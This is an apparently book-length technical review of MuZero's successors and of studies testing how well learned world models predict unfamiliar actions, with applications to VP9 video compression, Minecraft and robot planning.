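Stochastic MuZero separates the effect of an action from the chance event that follows it. It learns to do this without a list of possible chance events, as Schrittwieser (2022) explains in the blog post *Planning in Stochastic Environments with a Learned Model*. During training, an encoder network reads the later observation and assigns what happened to one of a fixed number of categories. The rest of the model learns to predict these categories in advance.

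In the puzzle game 2048, this version clearly beat the original MuZero and also beat the best earlier programs, which had used the game's real simulator. In backgammon, it outplayed GNU Backgammon's Grandmaster setting, which examines several million positions per move, while searching far fewer itself. In Go, which involves no chance, it was as strong as the original.

The categories the model learned are more informative than its scores. In backgammon it used 21 outcomes, the number of distinct rolls of two dice (six doubles and 15 other pairs). In Go, which involves no chance, it used one. Nobody had programmed either number into the model. So a model trained only to help with winning can learn part of a game's real structure, if that structure affects who wins.

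The same method might cover more than dice. The abstract of the conference paper, also called *Planning in Stochastic Environments with a Learned Model*, mentions environments "so large and complex that they appear stochastic to a finite agent". This is close to the big world hypothesis, since an agent that cannot model everything could treat the rest as chance. But in 2048, backgammon and Go, the player sees the whole board, and the odds of a dice roll never change. The program's 32 categories are plenty for the 21 possible dice rolls, but they would have to lump together most of the ways a person might answer a question.

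### Learning from less practice or from recordings

In *Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning by Planning with a Learned Model* (2021), Schrittwieser, Hubert and colleagues reduced the amount of new play by having MuZero search old positions again more often, while keeping total computation the same. With 2 billion frames per Atari game, the median score was 1,332% of the human tester's. With 200 million it was 1,006%, compared with 731% for the 2019 version. With 20 million, or just under four days of play per game, it fell steeply to 127%. EfficientZero continued this line of work with much less play still.

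MuZero Unplugged is the version of this method in which the program makes no new moves and only searches recorded positions. It learned from recordings of DQN, an earlier DeepMind program, playing 46 Atari games, with 200 million frames per game. It equalled or beat that DQN player in 44 of the 46 games, sometimes scoring more than 20 times as much. It can outscore DQN because its search can combine good decisions from many recorded games.

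The researchers also compared ways of training the policy and of choosing actions. The numbers are median scores on the recorded-games benchmark's scale, not percentages of human play.

| How the program chooses an action | Policy trained to copy the recordings | Policy trained on search results |
|---|---|---|
| From the policy | 54.0 | 203.2 |
| By highest value | 159.2 | 239.9 |
| By tree search | 169.7 | 265.3 |

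Training on search results instead of recorded actions raised the policy's score by about 149 points, and searching at decision time added another 62. This agrees with Hamrick and colleagues' conclusion that search helps mostly through training, and it comes from different games and a different kind of data.

Even in training, a full tree search may be unnecessary. *Efficient Offline Policy Optimization with a Learned Model* (2022) kept a learned model but used it to look only one step ahead when estimating how much better an action is than the policy's average. On recorded Atari games, this method outperformed MuZero Unplugged by 43%, and it took one hour to reach a score that took MuZero Unplugged 17.8 hours on the same hardware. The paper suggests that tree search might struggle with recorded games because, among other reasons, they cover the possible actions poorly and outcomes are random.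 The one-step method remained stable when the learned model was inaccurate, probably because errors build up less over a short prediction.

A fixed set of recordings also limits what any model can learn. In the MuZero Unplugged paper, Schrittwieser and colleagues note that if an action never appears in the data, the network cannot learn the correct reward for it. In ordinary training, the program may eventually try the action and correct its estimate, but a program trained only on recordings has no chance to do so until someone puts it to use.

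MuZero Unplugged had uneven results when trained on fewer recordings. With 1% of the data, or 2 million frames, it scored 252 in Breakout, while the best rival method scored 61. In Pong, it lost with a score of −16, while the same rival won with 19. Pong is one of the simplest Atari games, so when data is limited, a method that succeeds on hard games may still fail on an easy one.

### Several conditions relaxed at once

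*In-Context Planning with Latent Temporal Abstractions* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines these changes in I-TAP, a planner that learns from recordings to control simulated robots. It must handle continuous actions, random outcomes and factors it cannot observe, such as a change in the load a robot carries.

I-TAP compresses each observation and the short sequence of actions that follows it into a small stack of codes. A second network predicts which codes are likely to come next, and Monte Carlo tree search plans over the codes instead of individual actions. If each stack covers five actions, a plan of ten stacks covers 50 steps but requires only ten decisions. The program then decodes the best stack, carries out its first action and plans again.

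The prediction also depends on a short record of recent events. If a simulated robot has been drifting to one side, that record can reveal a hidden force, and the planner can allow for it without changing any network weights. This partly answers the objection that open-world planners must cope with hidden state. It works when the recordings include that kind of hidden factor and recent events are enough to identify it.

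Unlike MuZero, I-TAP is also trained to reconstruct observations and actions, which matters for planning toward other goals because its model has to keep details that MuZero could ignore. In the earlier example of the lamp and the door, this training would put some pressure on the model to track the lamp if the lamp were visible. But I-TAP still searches for plans that raise the predicted return, as the recordings define it.

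Luo and colleagues report that I-TAP matched or beat strong competing methods on simulated walking and running tasks and on tasks with a many-jointed robot hand. They designed its search to prefer actions that resemble the recorded ones, which keeps it where the model is likely to be accurate. This is sensible because search can go badly wrong elsewhere, but it also keeps the planner close to what somebody has already done.

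Other work, including UniZero, trains a single network on several games. This weakens the objection that every game needs its own network, although each game still has its own score and controls.

### The conditions that remain

The table sets the furthest that any of these successors goes on each supplied condition beside what its designers still provide.

| Condition | Furthest change | Still supplied |
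|---|---|---|
| 1. Transition rules | Learned, including chance events | The number of chance categories |
| 2. Legal actions within the search | No list below the current position | The legal moves in the current position of a board game |
| 3. Endings | Learned values, as in MuZero | Games and tasks that end |
| 4. The set of actions | Very large or continuous | The controls themselves |
| 5. Observations | Recent history reveals some hidden factors | The choice of what to observe |
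| 6. Reward | None | A score for every task |
| 7. Resets and practice | Recordings replace new play | Recordings from a program that practised |

Progress on the last condition is smaller than it looks. MuZero Unplugged learns from recordings instead of practising, but DQN made those recordings by playing 200 million frames of each game, in an environment that could restart after every failure. For a task such as running a company, useful recordings would have to come from people or machines that had already tried a wide range of actions, including some with bad results.

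None of these programs chooses its own controls or source of observations. Sampled MuZero can handle 56 action dimensions, but each is a movement of a simulated body, and no combination of them affects anything outside the simulation. The reward is also the same kind of number as in the original MuZero. Even when the program learns entirely from recordings, they include the score at every step.

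## Tests of the learned model away from its training data

MuZero and its successors earned their scores mostly in situations like those in their training. A planner for the open world would also have to compare actions it has never tried, and its model would help only if its predictions for those actions were roughly right. Several groups have tested this by examining the components of trained MuZero networks and comparing the model's predictions with what really happens.

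### Measuring the model's errors

The most direct tests are in *What model does MuZero learn?*, by Jinke He and three colleagues at Delft and Leiden. They chose three tasks with no hidden information and no randomness. In Cart Pole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. In Lunar Lander, it fires engines to land a small craft. In the Atari game Breakout, it bounces a ball to knock out bricks. They trained 30 MuZero agents on each of the first two tasks and 20 on Breakout, and saved each agent's network at several points in training.

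Their measure compares two sums. For a sequence of h actions from a given state, the real environment pays rewards r and the learned model predicts rewards u:

v = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γʰ⁻¹rₕ₋₁

v̂ = u₀ + γu₁ + … + γʰ⁻¹uₕ₋₁

The value prediction error is |v − v̂|, the absolute difference between the true return v and the model's prediction v̂. In Cart Pole, every step with the pole upright earns one point. Suppose ten pushes to the left would make the pole fall after six steps, but the model predicts that it stays up for all ten. Without discounting, the true return is 6, the prediction is 10 and the error is 4.

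This measure leaves out MuZero's value network, which normally estimates the total reward beyond the last simulated step. Including it could hide the errors of a bad dynamics model, because a good value network can make up for them.

To test the model on a whole policy, He and colleagues averaged the differences over the action sequences that the policy would produce, then took the absolute value of that average. This test is lenient because opposite errors cancel. If the model overestimates one sequence by 2 and underestimates an equally likely one by 2, the error for the policy is zero.

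### Familiar and unfamiliar actions

The model should do best on the agent's own policy, since that policy generated its training data. Over short horizons, the errors were close to zero in all three tasks. They grew steadily with longer horizons, even though He and colleagues tested no more steps than were unrolled in training (ten in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, five in Breakout). The researchers conclude that MuZero's models cannot be fully value-equivalent, because the models do not predict values accurately enough even for this policy.

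The next test covered every possible action sequence of a fixed length. Cart Pole, for example, has two actions, so there are 2⁸ = 256 sequences of eight. For each state, the researchers ranked the sequences by how likely the agent was to choose them, and compared the ranking with the model's errors. The less likely a sequence was, the larger the error tended to be. This pattern held in every task and at every stage of training. It seemed to become clearer as training went on, possibly because a well-trained agent hardly varies its play, so its recent data covers fewer alternatives.

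Most action sequences that the agent is unlikely to choose are bad, such as pushing the cart the same way until the pole falls, and a planner doesn't need an exact estimate of how bad they are. It matters more whether the model assigns a high value to a good policy that the agent has not yet learned, so He and colleagues used the model from one point in training to evaluate the same agent's policy from another.

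Each model was most accurate for the policy from its own stage of training. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors when evaluating later policies. This may be because, for example, a lander that has mostly crashed has little data about gentle landings. A deeper search would not help, because the search can find a good plan only if the model predicts that the plan is good.

The pattern was weaker in Breakout, perhaps because different policies earn much the same reward over only five steps. When the researchers extended the horizon to 50 steps in all three tasks, the errors became much larger and the mismatch between models and policies from different stages grew. The models had trained on much shorter predictions, so some of the increase comes from errors compounding over the extra steps.

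MuZero learns despite this, and the agents in this study improved with training. An early model does not have to evaluate the final policy correctly, as long as planning with it finds a slightly better policy than the current one. The agent then plays slightly better, collects data from new situations and corrects its model. In a game, this cycle can repeat thousands of times. A planner that had to get a large, unfamiliar plan right at the first attempt would have no chance to make these corrections first.

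### Searching without the policy prior

The model's errors about unusual plans matter only if the search considers those plans, and MuZero's policy prior usually steers the search away from them. To test how well the model supports planning without this guidance, He and colleagues used what they call free search, which replaces the prior with a uniform one that rates every action as equally promising.

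Under MuZero's selection formula, an untried action with a prior of 0.01 scores only about 0.09 after 50 simulations. With four actions and a uniform prior, it would score about 2.2, so the search would have tried it long before then.

The researchers also replaced the value network in the search with random rollouts, which play random actions inside the model and add up the predicted rewards. They limited the planning horizon to 16 steps in Cart Pole, 128 in Lunar Lander and 32 in Breakout. For comparison, they ran the same searches with the true environment in place of the learned model.

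| Search with the learned model | Cart Pole | Lunar Lander | Breakout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform prior (free search) | Works to some degree, far below the true model | Fails completely | Fails completely |
| Learned policy prior | Beats the policy alone, given enough simulations | Beats the policy alone, given enough simulations | Does not beat the policy alone |

Even where search with the prior improved on the policy, the improvement was small compared with what the true model made possible. So in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, errors in the learned model kept the search from finding better plans that it could find with the true model.

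Free search is a harsh test, but its random rollouts cannot explain the whole failure. These rollouts consist largely of actions the agent would never choose, and they run for 128 steps, far more than the ten on which the Lunar Lander model trained. The searches with the learned prior used the same kind of rollout and still improved on the policy in Lunar Lander, so much of the failure must come from the actions that the search considered in the tree.

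A good prior helps any search, even one with a perfect model, because it saves simulations. If that were its only benefit here, running more simulations should have made up for its absence. The gap between searches with and without the learned prior shrank quickly as simulations increased with the true model, but not with the learned model. The gap was also larger with the learned model, except in Breakout. He and colleagues suspected that the prior was also keeping the search where the model was accurate. They tested this in Cart Pole after 2,000 training steps and found that the model's errors along the simulated paths were smaller when the search used the learned prior.

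MuZero has no explicit estimate of its model's uncertainty, but the prior serves as a rough substitute. The prior is trained to match the agent's behaviour, which also produces the model's training data. Actions that the agent often chooses therefore get a high prior, and the training data is likely to include their results.

When the best plan is unlike anything a planner like MuZero has done, a search guided by the prior will probably never consider it. Without the prior, the search reaches that plan along with many bad ones that the model mistakenly rates highly, and it cannot tell them apart. An AI that surprised its designers with a long plan in an unfamiliar domain would have to avoid both problems, and nothing in MuZero's design does this.

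He and colleagues suggest that the model's main contribution may be that learning to predict several steps ahead gives the network better representations of values and policies, whether or not the search makes much use of the predictions. They warn that their conclusions do not carry over directly to methods that add other training losses. Their three tasks are also small and deterministic, and the networks for Cart Pole and Lunar Lander are tiny, with latent states of eight and ten numbers. Larger networks with more varied data might generalise better. Even so, the tasks suited MuZero, with no hidden information or randomness.

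### When a perfect model is not enough

Newer work shows that the prior's usual role in suggesting good actions can matter more than model error. *IMWM* (Gao, Han and colleagues, 2026) studied planners that start from 300 random action sequences, keep the 30 best and sample new ones around them, for 30 rounds. The researchers replaced the learned model with the true dynamics and left the rest of the planner unchanged.

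In a task where a simulated robot pushes a block to a target, this raised the success rate only from 66.2% to 76.8%. In another, where an agent must go through a doorway into the next room, the rate fell slightly, from 87.7% to 85.5%. When Gao and colleagues combined the learned model with a second network, trained on demonstrations to recognise promising actions, success rose to 94.7% with the block and 99.2% with the doorway.

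Most failures with the true dynamics occurred because the search did not propose a sequence of actions that would have reached the goal. The logged batches contained no such sequence in 127 of 139 failed attempts with the block and 86 of 87 with the doorway. No model can select a good plan that the search never proposes. This worsens the outlook for open-ended planning, because even with an accurate model of the world, the planner would face far more possible actions than it could examine.

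These results are consistent with the Cart Pole and Lunar Lander tests, where the true model did allow much better plans. Cart Pole has two actions at each step, so a search can cover many of the short action sequences, whereas a robot with continuous controls has infinitely many possible sequences.

### Boards and screens recovered from latent states

Prediction errors show that the model is wrong, but not what it gets wrong. In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained MuZero together with a decoder, a network that turns a latent state back into a picture of the game. They used 9 × 9 Go, Gomoku (five in a row on a 15 × 15 board), and the Atari games Breakout, Ms. Pac-Man and Pong. The decoder did not consistently change how well the programs played.

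In Go and Gomoku, the decoded boards matched the real ones well for several predicted moves but became blurred after about 20. The decoded Atari screens were worse. They lost small moving objects, such as the ghosts in Ms. Pac-Man, and in Breakout the ball was missing even before the model had predicted a single step. When Guei and colleagues ran the model from the start of a game to the end, its path stayed close to the real game in both board games but drifted in Atari. This fits the 2019 results, in which longer searches kept helping in Go but soon stopped helping in Atari.

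The final network had trouble with unfamiliar positions even without any imagined moves. The researchers showed it positions from the beginning of training, when the program still played almost at random. The network had last trained on such positions long before. Some of the decoded boards contained stones that were not there, and some of the Atari screens lacked bricks, ghosts or the ball.

They also decoded the states inside a Gomoku search tree. The decoded boards were clear for legal positions but blurry when the search placed a stone on an occupied point or continued after a player had won. Without a list of legal moves, the search sometimes reaches such states, more often near the end of a game or with a larger tree.

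The predicted values were more stable than the pictures. In one branch, White completed five in a row after Black had won, but the model kept predicting a win for Black. Across 500 games, the predicted values stayed accurate for about ten imagined moves past the end, twice as many steps as the model was unrolled for in training, so what MuZero learned about finished games evidently generalises a little beyond the training horizon. This stability is useful in Gomoku, where a win is final, but would do harm in a task where what happens after an apparent success still matters.

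These pictures come from networks that were trained to preserve the picture, so they may overstate how much of the game an ordinary MuZero model retains. Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021), in *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*, avoided this problem by training a decoder on MuZero's latent states without letting the decoder influence those states. In Chaser, a maze game, the ordinary model recorded the current position of the player's character precisely but lost it within five imagined steps. A version that also learned to reconstruct the screen kept track of it. The character's position affects the score, so training on rewards and values alone did not preserve something the task required.

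de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing MuZero Models*, had found a related mismatch in MountainCar, where a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. A latent state computed from a real observation and one imagined for the same moment often lay in quite different regions of the latent space, as the original loss allows. Yet the states computed from observations reproduced most of the car's position and speed, which the model had never had to predict. A learned model can therefore represent much of the true state and still fail to carry it forward consistently.

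### Why errors can cancel out

Blurred boards raise the question of how MuZero plays so well. Guei and colleagues answer that the search averages many value estimates, and the errors partly cancel. If the true value of a move is μ and the error of estimate t is δₜ, the average after n estimates is

μ + (δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δₙ)/n.

Suppose four estimates are wrong by +0.3, −0.2, +0.1 and −0.2. The errors cancel, so the average is exactly right. If all four estimates are instead 0.2 too high, the average is also 0.2 too high, and more simulations will not fix it.

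In Go, the model's errors tended to cancel out, so averages over 15 or 30 successive imagined states were much more accurate than single estimates. In Gomoku, the error stopped growing at about 0.2, on a scale where a loss is −1 and a win is 1. In Pong, averaging made no real difference because the errors were consistently in the same direction, but they stayed small enough not to hurt the model's play.

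Results with larger search trees were consistent with this. More simulations helped in Go and Gomoku and made no difference in Pong. In Breakout and Ms. Pac-Man, scores fell once the search reached thousands of simulations per move, possibly because errors deep in the tree began to outweigh the benefit of searching deeper.

This is reassuring about the positions that a trained program normally encounters. Guei and colleagues measured the errors along games the programs had played, so most of the moves were ones the policy already favoured. They also compared the network's value estimate for each imagined state with its estimate for the corresponding real position. If both estimates had the same error, the measured error would be zero.

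He and colleagues tested the less familiar plans. Their measure of error for a policy also lets overestimates and underestimates cancel, yet early models still made large errors about later policies. This suggests that those errors are mostly in one direction, at least in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, so averaging would not remove them. The two studies are consistent if averaging works for small errors near the program's usual play but fails for the larger, one-sided errors further from it.

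### New levels and new tasks

In the same study as the Chaser experiment, Anand and colleagues tested MuZero on changes of level and changes of goal. These test different parts of what a program has learned.

The test on new levels used Procgen, a set of 16 video games that generate their own maps and backgrounds. MuZero trained on 500 levels of each game and then played levels outside that set. The walls, enemies and coins behaved the same way, but their arrangement and appearance changed. The scores below are averages over the 16 games, on a scale from 0 for the lowest possible score in a game to 1 for the highest.

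| Program | Score on unseen levels |
|---|---|
| Q-learning, without a model | 0.36 |
| Q-learning that also learns a model but does not search | 0.45 |
| MuZero | 0.50 |
| MuZero, also reconstructing the screen | 0.57 |
| MuZero, also matching states that occur close together in time | 0.63 |
| MuZero, also predicting its own later latent states | 0.64 |

In the second row, learning a model without searching in it gave about two thirds of MuZero's advantage over plain Q-learning. This supports the suggestion that a model helps partly by improving the network's representations.

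The last three versions use self-supervised losses, which train the model on the observations themselves as well as on the reward. These losses made more difference here than search did. They hardly helped with only ten training levels but helped a great deal with 100 or more. The model apparently needs training on enough different surroundings before its description of them generalises.

New tasks were much harder. Meta-World is a set of 50 tasks for a simulated robot arm, such as pushing an object or picking one up. Anand and colleagues trained programs on either 10 or 45 of these tasks, then tested them on others without further training.

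| Program | 10 tasks: trained | 10 tasks: new | 45 tasks: trained | 45 tasks: new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 85.2% | 6.8% | 55.9% | 10.8% |
| MuZero | 97.6% | 26.5% | 77.2% | 17.7% |
| MuZero with screen reconstruction | 97.8% | 25.0% | 74.9% | 18.5% |

MuZero did better than Q-learning on the new tasks but still failed at roughly three quarters or more of its attempts. Both programs were nearly perfect when the task stayed the same and only the goal's position changed. So the difficulty is in pursuing a different outcome, which a program that plans about the open world would have to do all the time.

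The success rates were low partly because nobody told the programs what the new reward was. A person given no instructions would also do badly. A program that has learned to push objects with a robot arm has no information that it should now pick one up, however well it predicts how the arm and the objects will move.

Anand and colleagues consider this a possible main cause, but they also suggest others. The training data came from attempts at the training tasks, so it may not have covered the movements that the new tasks require. Training on rewards and values may also have taught the model too much about what mattered in the old tasks and too little about the rest, as in the earlier example of the lamp and the door. Lost detail is probably not the whole problem, though, because reconstructing the screen made almost no difference on new tasks, even though it had helped with new levels.

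Further practice closed much of the gap. After 10 million steps on the new tasks, with the reward now available, MuZero succeeded 94.1% of the time in the smaller benchmark and 76.7% in the larger one. It learned faster than a program starting from scratch, so some of its earlier knowledge was useful. In the larger benchmark it had little advantage over Q-learning, which finished slightly ahead at 78.1%. MuZero reached new goals mainly by practising them, and the researchers describe the transfer as weak.

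### Filling in the missing actions

More varied data is the obvious remedy for a model that is wrong about untried actions. Pandya (2026) tested this remedy in *pico-WAM* on Push-T, a task in which a simulated robot pushes a T-shaped block onto a target. The program learned from 164 demonstrations and included a dynamics model and a policy that imitates them. The program was small and had one main task, but Pandya repeated the training 15 times and compared the versions closely.

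Trained only on the demonstrations, the model predicted the results of demonstrated actions well. For random actions, its predictions of the block's movement were on average worse than assuming the robot did nothing. Planning with this model made the program perform worse than using its policy alone. The scores below are the largest share of the target that the block covered during an attempt.

| Training data for the model | Policy alone | Search around the policy's plan |
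|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 72.1% | 43.8% |
| Demonstrations and altered actions | 71.4% | 78.4% |

For the second row, Pandya returned the simulator to points in the demonstrations, altered the next eight actions at random and recorded what happened. Adding these branches to the training data cut the error in the block's position under random actions from 14.8 pixels to 7.1, and search became helpful. The program's policy hardly changed, so nearly all the improvement came from better predictions.

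The repair was incomplete. The planner still predicted that its chosen plans would reduce the cost by the equivalent of 10.9 pixels, but they reduced it by only 1.2. Search with the true simulator reached 89.9%. A simpler program that only imitated the demonstrations reached 78.3%, about the same as the repaired planner.

The method also depends on resets, because each branch has to start from an earlier moment. A planner in the open world could collect such data only by acting differently in similar situations, and it could not undo the results.

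Other recent planners try to stay close to familiar actions. *Skill-JEPA* (2026) gives a formal reason to do so. On the first candidates a planner samples, the model's error is at most its error on the training data plus a penalty that grows with the difference between the distributions of the candidates and the training data. The result covers only one prediction step and stops applying once the planner begins to refine its search, which is when the search would start to exploit the model's errors. *Back on Track* (2026), a study of robot planning, combines both approaches by adding varied play data to the model's training and then sampling actions near those of the existing policy. This reduces the exploitation of model errors without eliminating it.

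A planner can also subtract a penalty for uncertainty from a plan's score. In *Dream-MPC*, Spieler and Behnke (2026) use several value networks and measure uncertainty as the average of their estimates multiplied by the standard deviation. If the average is 10 and the standard deviation is 2, the uncertainty is 20, and a weight of 0.01 lowers the score by 0.2. The penalty helps only if the networks' estimates differ where they are unreliable. Networks trained on the same narrow data may all make the same mistake.

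All of these methods make planning more reliable by making it more conservative. *TD-M(PC)²* (2025) argues that restricting the search harms exploration, so it restricts the learned policy instead and leaves the planner free to try new actions. This makes sense where a failed experiment has minor consequences.

### A much larger model

Models trained on videos of many kinds of scene might avoid the problem because they have seen almost everything. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Gemini Robotics Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) describes a version of the video generator Veo 2 that was further trained on robot data. Given an image of a scene and a planned series of robot movements, it generates a video of what would follow. The team used it to predict how well eight robot policies would perform and checked the predictions with more than 1,600 trials on real robots.

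The model put the eight policies in nearly the right order, although it predicted lower success rates than the robots achieved. The researchers also tested it on unfamiliar scenes by changing the background, adding soft toys as distractions, or telling the robot to handle an object that its policy had never trained on. For the best policy, the model correctly predicted that new objects would reduce success the most and distractions the least. Its predicted success rates under the different changes had a correlation of 0.86 with the real ones.

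This is much broader than anything MuZero's model can do, and it weakens the case for treating the failures in Lunar Lander as typical of learned models in general. But the novelty was mostly in the scenes. The movements came from policies that had learned from expert demonstrations, and no planner searched the model for movements that would look successful. The Gemini Robotics Team's result therefore doesn't resolve the problem with free search. A closer test would let a planner choose the movements that score best inside the video model, including ones that no robot in the data had made, and then run them on a real robot.

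## Trials with video encoding, Minecraft and robots

DeepMind developed MuZero partly for problems without written rules. David Silver told the BBC, in *DeepMind's AI agent MuZero could turbocharge YouTube*, that nobody gives us a rulebook for the real world. MuZero's first commercial use was compressing YouTube videos. Other researchers have since applied learned models to robots and to Minecraft, whose world is far larger than any Atari game's. These trials lack some of the supplied conditions, and some of the robot planners can take on a new goal after training.

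### Compressing a video as a game

A codec is a program that compresses a video for transmission and reconstructs it for the viewer. VP9, an open-source codec that YouTube uses widely, gives each frame a compression setting, a whole number from 0 to 255. A lower setting preserves more detail but takes more bits. Whoever encodes the video chooses a target bitrate (the number of bits per second), and a part of the codec called rate control is designed to maximize quality within that target.

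The settings affect one another. If a video begins with a person talking and ends with sports highlights, using too many bits on the talking leaves too few for the sports. VP9 also builds some frames from others, so a badly compressed reference frame lowers the quality of the frames that depend on it. In *MuZero with Self-competition for Rate Control in VP9 Video Compression* (2022), Mandhane, Zhernov and colleagues replaced VP9's hand-designed rate control with a version of MuZero called MuZero-RC.

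VP9 goes through a video twice. The first pass measures properties such as the amount of motion in each frame, and the second encodes the frames in order. Before each frame is encoded, MuZero-RC receives the first-pass measurements for the entire video, the results for the frames encoded so far and the target bitrate. It therefore has a rough description of every frame still to come. Few planners in the open world could have comparable information about the future.

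The reward was harder to design, because the program had to improve quality while staying within the target. Mandhane and colleagues measured quality by the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which compares the encoded frames with the originals, in decibels (dB). The usual method subtracts a penalty for exceeding the target, but the right penalty depends on the video and the target. A version of MuZero trained this way needed, on average, 256% more bits than VP9's own rate control to reach the same PSNR.

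Mandhane and colleagues instead had the program compete against its own past results. For each combination of video and target, they kept moving averages of the quality (PSNR) and overshoot of past attempts. A new attempt earns +1 if it beats these averages and −1 if it does not. If both the new attempt and the averages are within the target, the higher PSNR wins. Otherwise, the smaller overshoot wins.

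Suppose the target is 512 kilobits per second and the record encoding uses 500, with a quality of 38.0 dB. An attempt at 510 and 38.2 dB scores +1. An attempt at 520 and 39.0 dB scores −1 despite its better quality, because it exceeds the target. The record rises as the program improves, so an encoding that scores +1 early in training may score −1 later. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that this amounts to a fixed penalty of one in a task whose state includes the record, so nobody has to tune the penalty for each video.

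A single win or loss at the end of a video gives little information about the individual frames, so Mandhane and colleagues also trained the network to predict the quality and size of the last encoded frame and the expected quality and bitrate of the whole video. They found these extra predictions crucial for learning a model that the search could use. Unlike in board games, the engineers had to decide what the model should track besides the result. This is feasible for a codec, where the relevant quantities are well known, but would be much harder for a planner whose future tasks nobody can list.

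### Bits saved without searching

Mandhane and colleagues tested the program on 3,062 five-second clips from a public collection of YouTube videos. They also tested an augmented version, whose reward favours using fewer bits when it cannot improve the quality. The table shows the average bitrate saving at equal quality, compared with VP9's own rate control. SSIM and VMAF are meant to reflect the quality people perceive.

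| Measure of quality | MuZero-RC | Augmented MuZero-RC |
|---|---|---|
| PSNR | 4.72% | 6.28% |
| SSIM | 3.68% | 5.11% |
| VMAF | 0.53% | 1.88% |

The savings are largest on the measure used in the reward, and much smaller on VMAF. MuZero-RC also exceeded its target less often than VP9's own rate control, in about 20% of cases compared with 64%. The augmented version exceeded it in 16%.

MuZero-RC ran 200 simulations per frame during training but none in these tests. Rate control has to be fast, so the program used the setting that its policy rated most likely. In one clip, it saved bits during the first 140 frames and used them for a scene change near the end, whereas VP9's own rate control ran short of bits. The program made no forecast when it chose those settings, although the result looks like planning and Mandhane and colleagues describe it that way. Its training had taught it to react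 to measurements that already showed the scene change coming. While it encoded the clip, it was a pseudoconsequentialist, like the earlier Ms. Pac-Man agent.

### Real videos in a closed environment

The program trained on 20,000 real videos and then had to handle videos it had never seen. DeepMind's *MuZero’s first step from research into the real world* (2022) contrasts this with board games, which tend to have a single known environment. New videos test generalisation, as new levels do in Procgen.

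The training environment was still closed, in that a compression setting could affect only the size and quality of the frames in that video. On YouTube, it might also affect whether someone keeps watching, what the company pays for bandwidth, or which videos people upload next. MuZero-RC never observed these effects and received no reward for them. Its model covered nothing after the last frame, just as a chess model covers nothing after the game, so it could not plan to keep a viewer watching.

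Kahn (2022), in *YouTube video streaming now using A.I. that mastered chess and Go*, reported that the MuZero video encoding program did badly on slideshows. Viewers care about the slides, but the program often used its bits on the transitions between them, because those frames changed the most. Chenjie Gu, one of the DeepMind researchers, explained that the program does not understand how people experience video. YouTube's engineers fixed the problem with hand-written rules for slideshows. More search would probably not have helped, because neither the reward nor the model included the viewer.

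As in a game, the program could also practice by encoding the same video from the start any number of times, and a bad attempt wasted only computing time. Its training used 400 million frames. About 3,000 processor cores ran the encoder for 15 hours.

In February 2022, DeepMind said the program was running on a portion of YouTube's live traffic and had reduced bitrate by an average of 4%. Zhernov told Kahn that YouTube was using it for most of its videos. Google DeepMind's *MuZero, AlphaZero, and AlphaDev* (2023) reports that the company had extended the work to decisions about how to group frames and which to use as references. It mentions further savings but gives no figure. An undated Google DeepMind page, *AlphaZero and MuZero*, says MuZero helps compress YouTube videos.

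Commercial use therefore expanded from one encoding decision to several. Zhernov's description of the first application as "one tiny step into the real world" seems right. The application shows that MuZero's training method can be useful outside games if engineers can turn the task into something like a game, but not that the method can find and model the consequences the engineers left out.

Kahn also mentions a use that DeepMind had no part in. In late 2020, the US Air Force said it had used an open-source version of MuZero to control the radar on a modified U-2 spy plane during a simulated strike.

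### Learning Minecraft inside a model

Minecraft generates a new, unbounded world of blocks for every game. Players gather materials to make tools, then use the tools to reach better materials. An experienced player takes about 20 minutes to find a diamond, which is 24,000 actions at 20 per second.

*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis et al., 2023) introduced DreamerV3, which learned to find diamonds in Minecraft without human demonstrations. The paper appeared in *Nature* in 2025. DreamerV3 has three parts: a world model that predicts what follows from each action, a critic that estimates the value of a situation, and an actor that chooses actions. The world model predicts rewards, as MuZero's does, but it also learns to reconstruct observations and to predict whether the game continues.

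The actor and critic train on sequences that the world model imagines. Starting from a recorded situation, the actor picks an action, the model predicts the result, and this repeats for 16 steps. The program then works backwards through the sequence and computes a return for each step,

R = r + γc[(1 − λ)v + λR′].

Here r is the predicted reward, v is the critic's estimate, R′ is the return already computed for the following step, and λ sets the balance between v and R′. The number c is 1 if the model predicts that the game continues and 0 if it predicts that the game ends. A predicted death therefore removes all later rewards from the sum, whereas MuZero's search has no such signal.

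Training makes the actor more likely to choose an action in similar situations if its return is higher than the critic expected, and less likely if the return is lower. For example, if the critic expected 0.5, a return of 0.8 makes the action more likely and a return of 0.3 makes it less likely. Once trained, the actor chooses actions directly, without a tree search.

MuZero searches its model each time it acts, whereas DreamerV3 uses its model only to practise. This fits the earlier finding that most of the benefit of MuZero's search comes during training. Because DreamerV3's actor can use only what it has already practised, its skill in Minecraft is weak evidence of whether a program can work out a new plan when it needs one.

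Sixteen steps cover less than a second of play, so the critic has to estimate all the reward that comes later. With DreamerV3's discount factor of 0.997, a reward 24,000 steps away shrinks by a factor of about 10³¹, so a distant diamond would have almost no effect on the first few actions. The task instead rewards 12 items, chosen by people, that lead up to the diamond, such as the iron pickaxe. These rewards divide a 20-minute task into shorter ones.

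Every DreamerV3 agent that Hafner and colleagues trained on Minecraft found at least one diamond within 100 million steps, or about 58 days of continuous play. This is not a success rate per game, since an agent counts if it found a diamond at any point during training. The other algorithms they compared got no further than the iron pickaxe. The researchers also changed how blocks break, because an actor that chooses its actions partly at random has difficulty holding a key down for long.

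DreamerV3 used the same settings for more than 150 tasks and outperformed MuZero on the 57 Atari games with far less computation. When Hafner and colleagues stopped different training signals from shaping the model, they found that performance depended mostly on reconstructing the observations and less on predicting rewards and values. MuZero's success shows that a model can work without reconstructing observations, but DreamerV3's results suggest that learning more about the environment than is needed to predict rewards and values is often useful, even when a program has only one reward.

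### Diamonds from recordings alone

A robot with a half-trained policy could break things, so learning entirely from recordings would be safer. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, tried this in Minecraft with a new version, Dreamer 4. It trained on 2,541 hours of recorded human play, including the mouse and keyboard actions, without playing the game itself.

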